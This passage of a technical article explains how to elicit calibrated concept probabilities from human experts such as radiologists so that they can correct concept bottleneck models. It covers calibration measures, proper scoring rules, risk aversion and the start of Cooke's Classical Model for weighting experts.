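# Eliciting calibrated concept labels from human overseers: scoring rules, expert weighting and concept models

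## Concept models and why an overseer's confidence matters

A concept model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. From an input such as an X-ray, it first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties of the input that people have names for. It then uses those concepts to predict a final label, such as a diagnosis. An ordinary neural network predicts the diagnosis directly from the pixels, so a doctor has no intermediate predictions to check. The standard design is the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on photographs of birds and on knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). For the knees, the concepts were findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label was a grade of arthritis.

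A person can correct a concept that the model has wrong, and the model then recomputes its label. Suppose a model reads chest X-rays for signs of cancer, and one of its concepts is "lung lesion", a patch of abnormal tissue in the lung. On one X-ray, the model gives a lesion a 20% probability. The radiologist overseeing it thinks there is a lesion, but she is only 70% sure. Researchers in this field have mostly assumed that she will answer yes or no. For the model to use her 70% instead, her probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the findings she rates at 70% are really there. People do not reliably give calibrated probabilities when asked. Psychologists, forecasters and risk analysts have spent decades on ways to get better ones, mostly for direct questions about facts and future events.

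### From image to concepts to label

A concept encoder *g* turns the X-ray *x* into a list of concept values, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), each usually a probability between 0 and 1. A label predictor *f* turns that list into the final prediction, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*) = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The model is called a "bottleneck" because *f* receives only the concept values, not the image. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) built a real counterpart of the running example. Their model has 11 concepts, including mass, nodular disease and opacities, and six labels, including pneumonia and suspicious malignancy. A radiologist specified which concepts bear on which diagnosis, and linked mass and nodular disease strongly to malignancy.

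An intervention replaces one or more predicted concept values with a person's own and recomputes *f*. In an invented example, *f* computes the log-odds of malignancy as −3 + 4*ĉ*, where *ĉ* is the value for "lung lesion" and all other concepts are held fixed. The model predicts *ĉ* = 0.2, which gives a 10% probability of malignancy. If the radiologist enters a plain yes (*ĉ* = 1), the probability rises to 73%. If she enters 0.7, it rises to 45%. A clinic that orders a CT scan at 50% would scan this patient if the radiologist entered yes, but not if she entered 0.7.

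Koh and colleagues stress that such a change alters the value inside the model, not the patient's lung. It can still make the model's predictions much more accurate. On the knee X-rays, supplying the true values of just two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

Developers can train the two parts in three ways:

- Independent training fits *g* to predict the concept labels from images and, separately, fits *f* to predict the final label from the true concept labels.
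- Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the values that *g* puts out.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error on the final label plus the error on the concepts multiplied by a chosen weight.

The choice of training method affects how well corrections work later. In independent training, *f* learns from true concept values, which are what a perfect corrector would supply. In the knee experiment, the independently trained model did best when all ten concepts were replaced with their true values, and slightly worse than the others when none were. When Koh and colleagues set the concept weight in joint training too low, putting in the true values made the final predictions slightly worse, because the bottleneck values no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

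A plain concept bottleneck reduces each concept to one number, and accuracy suffers when the list of concepts leaves out something the label depends on. To address this, *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the model passes on a mixture of them. If the predicted probability is 0.2, the mixture is 0.2 times the "present" vector plus 0.8 times the "absent" one. If a radiologist answers yes, the model uses the "present" vector alone, while an answer of 70% would make the weights 0.7 and 0.3. Training includes random interventions to prepare *f* for them, but these only insert true labels, which are always 0 or 1.

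In both of these designs, a correction affects only the concept that the person corrects. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), the model learns which concepts go together, so telling it that a bird is mainly yellow also raises the probability of a yellow belly. This saves the overseer work, but a mistaken correction would also spread to related concepts.

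### Soft labels, in training and in use

A soft label gives a probability, or probabilities over several options, instead of the yes or no of an ordinary label. Examples are "Lung lesion: 0.7" and an annotator's judgment that a bird's beak is 70% likely to be dagger-shaped and 30% likely to be merely pointed.

An overseer's number can enter a concept model as a training label or as a correction in use. The usual training loss for a concept is cross-entropy, which for a label of 0.7 and a prediction *p* equals −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*). This is smallest at *p* = 0.7, so training pulls the encoder towards 0.7 on films like this one, where a hard label would pull it towards 1. A correction in use occurs when the radiologist overwrites the model's 20% for the patient in front of her. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, call these training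 with uncertainty and testing with uncertainty, and found that models trained only on hard labels often cope badly with uncertain corrections. A careless correction directly affects one patient's result. One careless training label has little effect among thousands, but overconfidence shared by all the annotators is not diluted in this way.

Much of this information already exists but is lost when datasets are made. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled by software that reads the radiologists' written reports. Where a report hedges, for instance with "may represent", the software records a "u" for uncertain. Uncertain labels are uncommon for lung lesions (0.57% of studies, compared with 3.65% labelled positive), but for pneumonia they outnumber positive labels by more than three to one. A "u" does not show whether the radiologist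 leaned towards yes or no, or whether the report was just vaguely worded, so anyone training a model has to guess. Irvin and colleagues got better results for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) by reading every "u" as a yes, and for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) by reading every "u" as a no, although with only 200 test studies the margins of error overlap.

For those 200 studies, three radiologists did grade their confidence, choosing between present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, and absent. The researchers then merged the four grades into yes or no and took a majority vote, so a radiologist who was 70% sure of a lesion would have counted the same as one who had no doubt.

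### Calibration and informativeness

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Informativeness is how far a judgment departs from an uninformative baseline. A good overseer needs both, and it is easy to have one without the other. In the table, three imaginary radiologists read the same 1,000 films, of which 40 show a lesion. This 4% base rate is close to the one in CheXpert.

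| Radiologist | Stated probability of a lesion | Films | Lesions present | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Grades her judgments | 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| | 5% | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| | 1% | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Is always certain | 100% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| | 0% | 960 | 12 | 1.25% |

The radiologist who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but her labels are useless because she could give them without looking at the films. Replacing the model's own prediction with her 4% would discard whatever the encoder had extracted from the image. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) likewise notes that a constant rain forecast passes the calibration test, but that a more refined one lets people fit their decisions to their own needs. The colleague who gives graded probabilities is just as well calibrated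 and also identifies 40 films that deserve a second look. The colleague who is always certain reports a lesion in each of the same 40, but 12 of them show none.

Her answers look the most informative of the three because she is so certain, but they are little more useful than the graded answers, since she is no better at telling which films show lesions. An uninformative answer is one that only repeats the concept's base rate. That rate is 50% when half of all cases are positive, but for a rare finding it might be 4%, which a reader can mistake for a confident no even if the overseer never looked at the film.

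People are commonly too certain. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells in images were to be cancerous. At the start, almost half of their answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, though they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. Psychologists call this over-extremity. Because the participants were novices, the size of the effect may not carry over to radiologists.

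The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the standard recipe for models, and it works for people too. Sort the judgments into bins by stated probability, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin *m*, take the average stated probability *p̄ₘ* and the share of findings actually present, *ōₘ*. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of judgments *nₘ* out of the total *n*:

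ECE = Σₘ (*nₘ* / *n*) · |*ōₘ* − *p̄ₘ*|

The first two radiologists in the table score 0, which is perfect. The one who is always certain scores 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.96 × 0.0125 = 0.024, an average gap of only 2.4 percentage points. Lesions are rare, so her many nearly correct zeros outweigh the 40 films on which she is overconfident by 30 points. The same paper also describes the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin alone. Hers would be 0.30.

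This also happens with real data. Collins and colleagues had 89 people recruited online each give probabilities for 28 groups of attributes on two bird photographs, then computed each person's expected calibration error (ECE). By this measure, most were reasonably well calibrated and a few were very poorly calibrated. But the researchers warn that correctly giving rare attributes, such as the colour purple, a probability of zero makes people look better calibrated than they are. They also had to score people against the typical attributes of each species, which may not match the bird in the picture.

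*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example of a deeper flaw in using ECE to judge people. In it, the true risks of a series of patients lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. A doctor who always says 50% gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. A doctor who knows and reports each patient's exact risk gets at least one third, because no two of her numbers are the same and ECE compares each with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. For ECE and the other calibration measures then in use, replacing all of a person's numbers with their average never makes the score worse, whatever the outcomes, so judging radiologists on ECE alone could reward them for ignoring differences between patients.

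### The overseer who is always right

Almost none of this comes up in the usual experiments on concept models, because they involve no fallible person. To simulate a correction, the experimenter copies the true concept value from the dataset into the model. Koh and colleagues did this in 2020 and called their bird results optimistic because they assume that experts identify concepts without mistakes. Recent papers still use the dataset's true values. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates interventions with them, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines an intervention as replacing a wrongly predicted concept with its true value. In their studies of real users, Bogani, Debole and colleagues define interventions more carefully in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), as people overriding concepts with their own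 values, which may or may not be true.

A radiologist can fall short of the ideal in at least three ways. First, the anatomy may hide the answer, as when a lesion sits behind the heart. Collins and colleagues point out that in such cases, as when a bird's tail is out of view, no human knows the answer, however expert. Second, the image may be too coarse or too dark to show a small lesion. Third, her skill may be limited. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that experts make errors, can be unaware of their own weak spots and often specialise in only part of their field. Irvin and colleagues compared their model with three individual radiologists, using the consensus of five others as the reference. The model did better than all three on three of the five findings tested.

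These cases call for different probabilities. When the heart hides the spot where a lesion might be, a calibrated radiologist stays close to the base rate, adjusted for whatever else she can see, rather than saying 50%. When she is unsure because her own skill is limited, the right probability depends on how often she has been wrong about similar films, which she may not know.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tests how mistaken corrections affect accuracy in an artificial task, where a model sorts pictures of fictional robots by their body parts. Without help, a standard concept bottleneck model sorted 84.5% of them correctly. Perfect corrections of all the concepts in doubt raised that to 92.0%. A simulated expert who was right 80% of the time raised it to 88.6% by correcting one concept per robot, but correcting every concept in doubt brought it back down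 to 86.0%. Corrections from a language model that was also right about 80% of the time lowered accuracy to 83.6%, worse than with no help. Most of its errors were about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The exact figures will not transfer to fields such as radiology. But every correction in this test was a plain yes or no, with no indication of which fifth were likely to be wrong, and a calibrated probability would show how much to trust each one.

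There are four main ways to try to get calibrated probabilities from overseers, or to manage without them. One is to pay overseers by a proper scoring rule, which gives them the highest expected payment when they report the probability they actually believe. Another is to test them on questions whose answers the analyst already knows and give more weight to those who do well, as in Roger Cooke's Classical Model for combining expert judgments. A third is to train overseers in judging probabilities and ask the question in a better form. The last is to stop asking for probabilities and estimate the uncertainty from something else, such as how often overseers disagree about the same film.

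## Paying for honest probabilities with proper scoring rules

A radiologist may not report how likely she really thinks a lesion is. She may say 90% when she believes 70%, because a missed cancer would look worse for her than an unnecessary scan. She may also say 100% to seem decisive, or 50% because she is in a hurry. Supporters of scoring rules conclude that a probability is worth collecting only if the person has a reason to report it truthfully, and they propose to provide that reason with money or points. A scoring rule sets in advance the reward for each combination of report and outcome. The rule is proper if, whatever she believes, no other report has a higher expected reward than reporting that belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward.

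The American statistician Leonard Savage made this case in a 1971 essay. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a Japanese-language commentary, reproduces much of the essay's practical advice. Savage wanted doctors, geologists and weather forecasters to state their real personal probabilities, because clients learn too little from "yes", "no" and "maybe". He recognised that experts also want to appear worth keeping and promoting. He also warned that if a client quietly corrects for an expert's pessimism, an expert who suspects this may adjust her numbers in turn, and soon neither of them knows what the numbers mean. He hoped that small or even symbolic payments, on top of the usual fee, would lead experts to ask themselves whether they really believed the numbers they gave.

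Self-deception is a worry as well as dishonesty. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) quotes the economist Drazen Prelec, who feared that even well-meaning people can fool themselves and become overconfident without an external test of their answers. A score lets a well-meaning radiologist check her judgment, provided that somebody eventually finds out whether the lesion was there.

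### The Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules

Let *r* be the reported probability of a lesion, and let *x* be 1 if the lesion is there and 0 if it is not. Three rules dominate the literature:

- The Brier or quadratic rule charges a loss of (*r* − *x*)².
- The logarithmic rule gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability that she assigned to the truth: log *r* if the lesion is there and log(1 − *r*) if it is not.
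- The spherical rule takes the probability that she assigned to the truth and divides it by √(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²).

To turn the Brier loss into pay, a clinic can offer $1 per film minus the loss. Suppose the radiologist believes that the probability is *p*. Her expected loss is then

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*pr* + *p* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on her report, and (*r* − *p*)² is zero only when *r* = *p*. An honest report is therefore her single best choice, which makes the rule strictly proper. If she believes 70%, her average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The 0.21 comes from her uncertainty about the film, which no report can reduce.

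The logarithmic rule's expected loss is the cross-entropy that developers use to train the encoder, and it is smallest when the report equals the belief. The spherical rule's expected score is the dot product of the belief (*p*, 1 − *p*) with a vector of length one in the direction of the report (*r*, 1 − *r*). It is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so when *r* = *p*.

A simpler scheme would pay her in proportion to the probability she gave to the truth: *r* dollars if the lesion is there and 1 − *r* dollars if it is not. If her belief is 70%, she expects 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.3 + 0.4*r*, which is highest at *r* = 1. She therefore expects 58 cents if she reports 70% and 70 cents if she reports 100%. Under this scheme, people do best to report 100% whenever they lean towards yes and 0% whenever they lean towards no, like the always-certain radiologist in the earlier table.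 Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that this linear score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

### What all proper rules have in common

There are infinitely many proper rules, and one theorem describes them all. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it from McCarthy's version of 1956 to the general form that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007. Savage's 1971 essay gave the version that most people cite. For a yes-or-no question, a rule is proper exactly when some convex function *G* (one that curves upwards or runs straight) generates its rewards:

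- if the answer is yes, *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*);
- if the answer is no, *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*).

Here *G*′ is the slope of *G*. The theorem also requires some technical conditions, mainly to deal with infinite scores.

The theorem has a geometric explanation. For a fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line as a function of the belief *p*, because it is an average of two fixed amounts weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. Under the theorem, the line for report *r* is tangent to the curve *G* at *r*. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so a person with belief *p* can do no better than to report *p*. If they report *r* instead, the expected reward they lose is the gap at *p* between the curve and the line for *r*. For the Brier rule, *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*) and the gap is (*r* − *p*)². If part of the curve is straight, every report along that part has the same line, so a person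 whose belief lies there has no reason to lie but also no reason to distinguish between those beliefs.

Savage interpreted the theorem economically, treating a proper scoring rule as a share in a business. Suppose a clinic orders a CT scan whenever the radiologist reports a probability of at least 50%, and gives her a small share of the resulting gains and losses. She has no reason to misreport, but also no reason to distinguish 60% from 90%, since both lead to a scan. A strictly proper rule is like a share in many such decisions, with thresholds spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem by Schervish that makes this exact by giving each threshold a weight. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule gives a threshold *q* a weight of 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 6.5 times as large at 4% as at 50%. The spherical rule gives about 2.5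 times as much weight to 50% as to 4%.

This favours the logarithmic rule for a rare and dangerous finding, where the clinic might act on a probability of a few per cent. Savage thought that a rule should make people work hardest on what the questioner most wants to know. He also doubted that the choice of rule would matter much to an expert who understood that she does best under any proper rule by reporting what she believes.

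### What the Brier score measures

The expected calibration error gave a perfect score to the radiologist who always states the base rate. The Brier score does not, as a decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows. Group the judgments by stated probability. In group *k*, let *rₖ* be the stated probability, *oₖ* the share of lesions actually present and *nₖ* the number of films, out of *n* films in all. The algebra of the proof above applies within each group, with *oₖ* in place of *p*, so the group's average loss is (*rₖ* − *oₖ*)² + *oₖ*(1 − *oₖ*). Averaging over the groups, with *o* for the overall share of lesions, gives

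Brier loss = Σₖ (*nₖ*/*n*)(*rₖ* − *oₖ*)² − Σₖ (*nₖ*/*n*)(*oₖ* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so a low value is good despite its name. Resolution is the credit for sorting films into groups with different rates of lesions. Uncertainty depends only on how common lesions are, which the radiologist cannot change. The next table applies all three rules to the imaginary radiologists who read 1,000 films with 40 lesions. The figures are totals over all films, and uncertainty is 38.40 for every radiologist.

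| Radiologist | Reliability | Resolution | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 0 | 0 | 38.40 | 168 | 961 |
| Grades her judgments | 0 | 18.24 | 20.16 | 87 | 979 |
| Is always certain | 3.75 | 18.15 | 24.00 | infinite | 976 |

The radiologist who grades her judgments ranks first under all three rules, but the rules disagree about the other two. Under the Brier and spherical rules, the always-certain radiologist is much more useful than the one who ignores the films. Under the logarithmic rule, she is infinitely worse because she gave zero probability to things that happened. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, note that, in general, all proper rules rank a perfect forecast first but can rank imperfect ones differently. Since every real overseer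 is imperfect, the choice of rule can determine which overseer looks better.

Comparing radiologists who read different films is harder, because a set with more lesions, or more obscure ones, produces higher losses for any reader. Meteorologists use skill scores, which divide the improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. With the base rate as the reference, the radiologist who grades her judgments scores (38.40 − 20.16)/38.40 = 0.475, and the one who is always certain scores 0.375. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper, so they are better suited to reporting performance than to setting pay. Murphy showed that the gain from misreporting under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of cases grows.

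### Concepts with several options

When a concept has more than two possible values, such as brown, grey or black for a bird's wings, the overseer reports a probability for each. The Brier loss sums the squared differences between her probabilities and the truth, coded as 1 for the actual colour and 0 for the others. With only two options, this gives twice the loss defined earlier. The logarithmic score is still the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual colour. The spherical score divides that probability by the square root of the sum of all her squared probabilities. All three remain strictly proper.

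The logarithmic and Brier rules differ in how they treat the options that turn out false. Suppose the wings are brown. One annotator said 60% brown and 40% grey, and another said 60% brown, 20% grey and 20% black. Their logarithmic losses are equal, but the first annotator's Brier loss is 0.32 and the second's is 0.24.

None of the three rules accounts for how close the options are to each other, which matters when grading severity. Suppose an arthritic knee is severe, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. One radiologist gave 30% to severe and 70% to moderate. Another gave 30% to severe and 70% to none. The Brier loss is 0.98 for both, though the second was much further off. We can fix this by splitting the scale into yes-or-no questions (is it at least mild, at least moderate, severe?) and adding up their Brier losses. The first radiologist then loses 0.49 and the second 1.47.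 Gneiting and Raftery note that sums of proper rules are proper, so reporting honest probabilities still minimizes the expected loss.

The rules differ most in how they punish a confident error. In the next table, a radiologist reports a lesion that is not there. The spherical column gives the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. The columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

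| Reported probability | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Spherical shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1.00 | infinite | 1.00 |

Under the Brier and spherical rules, giving a wrong answer 100% loses hardly any more than giving it 99%. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss at 100% is infinite. That discourages false certainty, but a clinic could not collect such a penalty. In an experiment that Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller discuss, Palfrey and Wang dealt with this by limiting reports to between 10% and 90%. That range would be far too narrow for lung lesions, since the radiologist who grades her judgments honestly reports 5% or less on 960 of her 1,000 films. Limits of 0.1% and 99.9% would cap the loss at 6.9. Even then, one wrong reference answer could cost a confident and correct radiologist more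 than many careless reports would, so the Brier rule is the safer basis for pay.

### A weak incentive near the truth

Under the Brier rule, misreporting a probability by 0.1 lowers the expected score by 0.01. At $1 per film, a radiologist who believes 70% and says 80% loses one cent on average, which is too little to motivate much care. Other smooth rules have the same problem, because the expected reward peaks at the honest report and is almost flat near that peak.

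One reply is that small misreports usually do little harm. If the score is a share in the clinic's business, a small misreport loses the radiologist little because it loses the clinic little. Reporting 51% instead of 49% may change whether a patient gets a scan, but at those probabilities scanning and not scanning are worth about the same to the clinic. This defence holds only to the extent that the scoring rule's weights match the decisions people make with the reported probability.

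Another option is to pay experts more. Savage agreed that larger payments would make an expert think harder, but he expected that they would also distort her reports, because people do not value money in proportion to its amount.

A more serious problem is getting her to look carefully at all. Suppose she can either skip the film and report the 4% base rate, or study it and give graded answers. Studying it reduces her average Brier loss from 0.0384 to 0.0202, as the earlier table shows. At $1 per film, careful reading earns her an extra 1.8 cents.

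Several economists and computer scientists have looked for the rule that best rewards such effort when payments must stay within fixed limits. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the V-shaped rule, which is the solution for one person deciding whether to make an effort on one question. The payment depends on the outcome and on whether the report is above, below or equal to the base rate, and it is highest for a correct answer that the base rate made surprising. With a 4% base rate and a maximum of $1, a report above 4% earns $1 if there is a lesion and 48 cents if there is not. A report below 4% earns nothing if there is a lesion and 52 cents if there is not. Repeating the base rate earns 50 cents.

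Careful reading now earns an extra 2.8 cents per film, the most that any proper rule within these limits can offer. Even a radiologist who always knew the truth would gain only 4 cents. If half the films showed lesions, she could gain up to 50 cents. So for rare findings, the choice of rule matters less than how much the clinic pays and which films it selects. The clinic could include a larger share of films with lesions in the paid set, but the radiologists' honest probabilities would then reflect that set's higher base rate, and the clinic would have to adjust them before using them on ordinary patients.

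The V-shaped rule also fails to elicit the graded probabilities that a concept model would need. It pays the same for 60% as for 90%, so it encourages the radiologist to look but not to say how sure she is. This matters little in the setting that Lu and colleagues study, where students review each other's homework and their comments on each point amount to yes, no or "don't know". But those three answers can't express a radiologist's 70% confidence. Because a sum of proper rules is proper, a clinic could add a small Brier payment to a V-shaped one. This would reward graded answers but slightly weaken the reward for effort.

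A film usually involves several concepts, and averaging their scores keeps the scheme proper. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, describe an alternative that pays people only for the item on which they expect to score highest. They consider it better for motivating effort, while averaging gives a less noisy score. Averaging also suits correcting a concept model, because it gives the radiologist something to gain on every concept, including the ones she finds hard.

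### Risk aversion

The proofs so far assume that people care only about their average reward. A risk-averse person will accept a lower average in return for less variation. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example with a Brier payment of up to 100. An analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst will report 50%.

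Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that this happens quite generally. On a yes-or-no question, under the standard rules, a risk-averse person reports something between her belief and 50%, and the more risk-averse she is, the closer she goes to 50%. Raising a report above 50% gives her more money if the answer is yes and less if it is no. An extra dollar is worth less to her in the case where she is already better paid, so she holds back. For the logarithmic rule and a common model of risk aversion, in which her attitude to a gamble does not depend on her wealth, the result has a simple form:

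reported odds = (true odds)^(1/(1 + *αb*)),

where *α* measures her risk aversion and *b* the size of the stakes. If *αb* = 0.1, a belief of 70% becomes a report of 68%, and 4% becomes 5%. If *αb* = 1, the reports are 60% and 17%. The pull is towards 50%, not towards the base rate, so for rare findings it produces false alarms.

With several options, risk aversion brings the reported probabilities closer together, but it can push one of them past an equal share. In one of their examples, someone who believes 30%, 5% and 65% reports the 30% as 35%, which is more than a third. The distortion also depends on how the question is asked. A risk-averse annotator who thinks brown, grey and black wings are equally likely answers truthfully when asked about all three, but distorts her answer when asked "brown or not?" If she believes 50%, 25% and 25%, she answers "brown or not?" truthfully but distorts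 her answer when asked about all three.

Shading reports towards the middle can also hide overconfidence. Palfrey and Wang found that reports seemed better calibrated under proper rules than under the linear rule. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest that participants' beliefs may have been just as extreme under the proper rules, with risk aversion pulling their reports towards the middle. A concept model uses only the reports, so the model might benefit from this effect. But the effect would depend on the size of the payments and on each person's attitude to risk, and it would also make reports less extreme even when an extreme probability was justified.

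Small payments, which Savage preferred, help if *α* stays fixed as the stakes shrink, as it does in the formula above. They don't help with people whose caution depends on a gamble's proportions, not its size, because scaling down all the payments leaves their reports unchanged. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller also cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which people were markedly risk-averse even over small sums.

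If the clinic knows how a radiologist values money, it can choose payments whose value to her equals the intended score. But measurements of risk aversion are noisy, and a person's mood can shift them. The clinic can instead keep the ordinary rule and correct the reports afterwards. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) estimates a person's beliefs and attitude to risk together, so that uncertainty about one carries over to the other. Under the logarithmic rule, if the clinic knows only that *αb* lies between 0 and 1, a report of 60% could reflect any belief from 60% to 69%.

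For a crowd of annotators, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller propose a correction that requires knowing only the distribution of risk attitudes in the population. It undoes the shading in each report under every possible attitude and averages the results. The correction is only approximate even for large crowds, where they present it as exact, because a report is also evidence about the person's attitude. For example, if everyone believes 70%, and half of them do not shade their reports while the other half have *αb* = 1, the method gives 71%. That is close enough for most training labels, but the method does not help with correcting one report about one patient.

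Liu and Saona's paper, dated 23 November 2026, builds risk aversion into the rule itself. For the same model of risk aversion, with strength *θ*, they prove a counterpart of Savage's theorem. A payment *s* is proper for such a person exactly when the transformed amounts e^(−*θs*) come from the tangents of a positive function that curves downwards. In practice, one can take a proper rule with scores between 0 and 1 and convert each score *s* into a payment of

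−(1/*θ*) log(1 − *s* + *s*e^(−*θ*)).

This is the certain sum that the person values as much as a lottery with a chance *s* of winning 1. Suppose the maximum payment is $100, which counts as one unit of money, and a radiologist with *θ* = 2 believes there is a 70% chance of a lesion. Under the plain Brier rule, she would do best to report about 60%. An honest report of 70% would earn her $91 if the lesion is there and $51 if it is not. The converted rule pays $77 and $29 instead, which makes 70% her best report. But the clinic has to know *θ*, because using the wrong value distorts her report again. Liu and Saona focus mainly on rewarding effort, and the rules that do this best in their model again distinguish only between reports above and below the base rate.

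The clinic can avoid measuring risk aversion by actually holding the lottery. Under the binarized scoring rule, the radiologist's score sets her chance of winning a fixed prize, so a Brier loss of 0.09 on a film gives her a 91% chance. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected chance of winning is 79% if she reports 70%, 75% if she reports 50%, and 70% if she reports 100%. Because she either wins the prize or gets nothing, she prefers a higher chance of winning however cautious she is. The method requires scores with a lower limit, so the clinic can use the logarithmic rule only if it restricts which probabilities she can report.

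Some randomness of this kind is hard to avoid. Liu and Saona prove that a rule with ordinary payments that is proper at every level of risk aversion in their model can reveal little more than which answer the person thinks is more likely. The lottery does better, but only for people who treat a 79% chance as exactly 79% when they make choices. Many people give some probabilities too much or too little weight. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that when such people face a rule adjusted to how they value money, they report these distorted weights, and recovering their actual beliefs takes a further calculation. In 2012, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller reviewed experiments on the lottery method and reported mixed results.

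## Testing and weighting experts with Cooke's Classical Model

Paying a radiologist by a proper scoring rule gives her a reason to report what she believes, but her beliefs may still be badly calibrated. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, concluded that analysts should test experts before using their estimates. In his Classical Model, experts who do better on test questions get more weight in the combined judgment.

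The main argument for testing is that many experts do badly. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, collected the calibration scores of 322 experts from studies done before 2006. Cooke's calibration score is the p-value from a test of the hypothesis that an expert's stated probabilities are right, and 73% of the experts scored below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting that hypothesis. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analyzed 6,761 judgments by 526 experts and found that the true values fell disproportionately often at the extremes of the experts' ranges or outside them, which is a sign of overconfidence. According to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, the calibration scores of experts on the same panel typically span several orders of magnitude.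 A plain average gives all of these experts equal weight.

Data from a study of melting ice sheets suggest, however, that an expert's score depends a good deal on which questions the analyst picks. Nane and Cooke recorded where the truth fell in each of 20 experts' distributions for 16 test questions. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. The experts could still have differed in calibration, because someone whose ranges are too narrow misses on both sides, and the high and low misses average out.

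Cooke set out the method in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Much of the early work was in nuclear safety, where engineers need probabilities for accidents that have hardly ever happened. The European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the method in a joint project on the consequences of reactor accidents. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) lists later studies on volcanoes, air traffic control and invasive carp in Lake Erie, among other subjects. The method is called "classical" because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test against data, as in classical statistics. The experts must accept in advance how the analyst will combine their answers, even if they disagree about the answers themselves. Cooke calls this rational consensus.

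### From ranges to a calibration score

In July 2018, ten specialists estimated how leaving the European Union would change British food prices (Barons and Aspinall, 2019, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*). They also answered test questions, called seed questions, about past price changes. Only the analysts had the answers. For every question, each specialist gave a lowest plausible value, a best estimate and a highest plausible value, which the analysts treated as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert's 5% quantile is the value she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below.

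Good seed questions come from the experts' own field and require the same kind of reasoning as the questions that matter. Hanea and Nane warn against testing only memory for facts. They also argue for at least 15 seeds if the workshop is long enough, rather than the eight to ten Cooke originally recommended. For a concept such as "lung lesion", someone would also have to establish the true answers, which is a separate problem.

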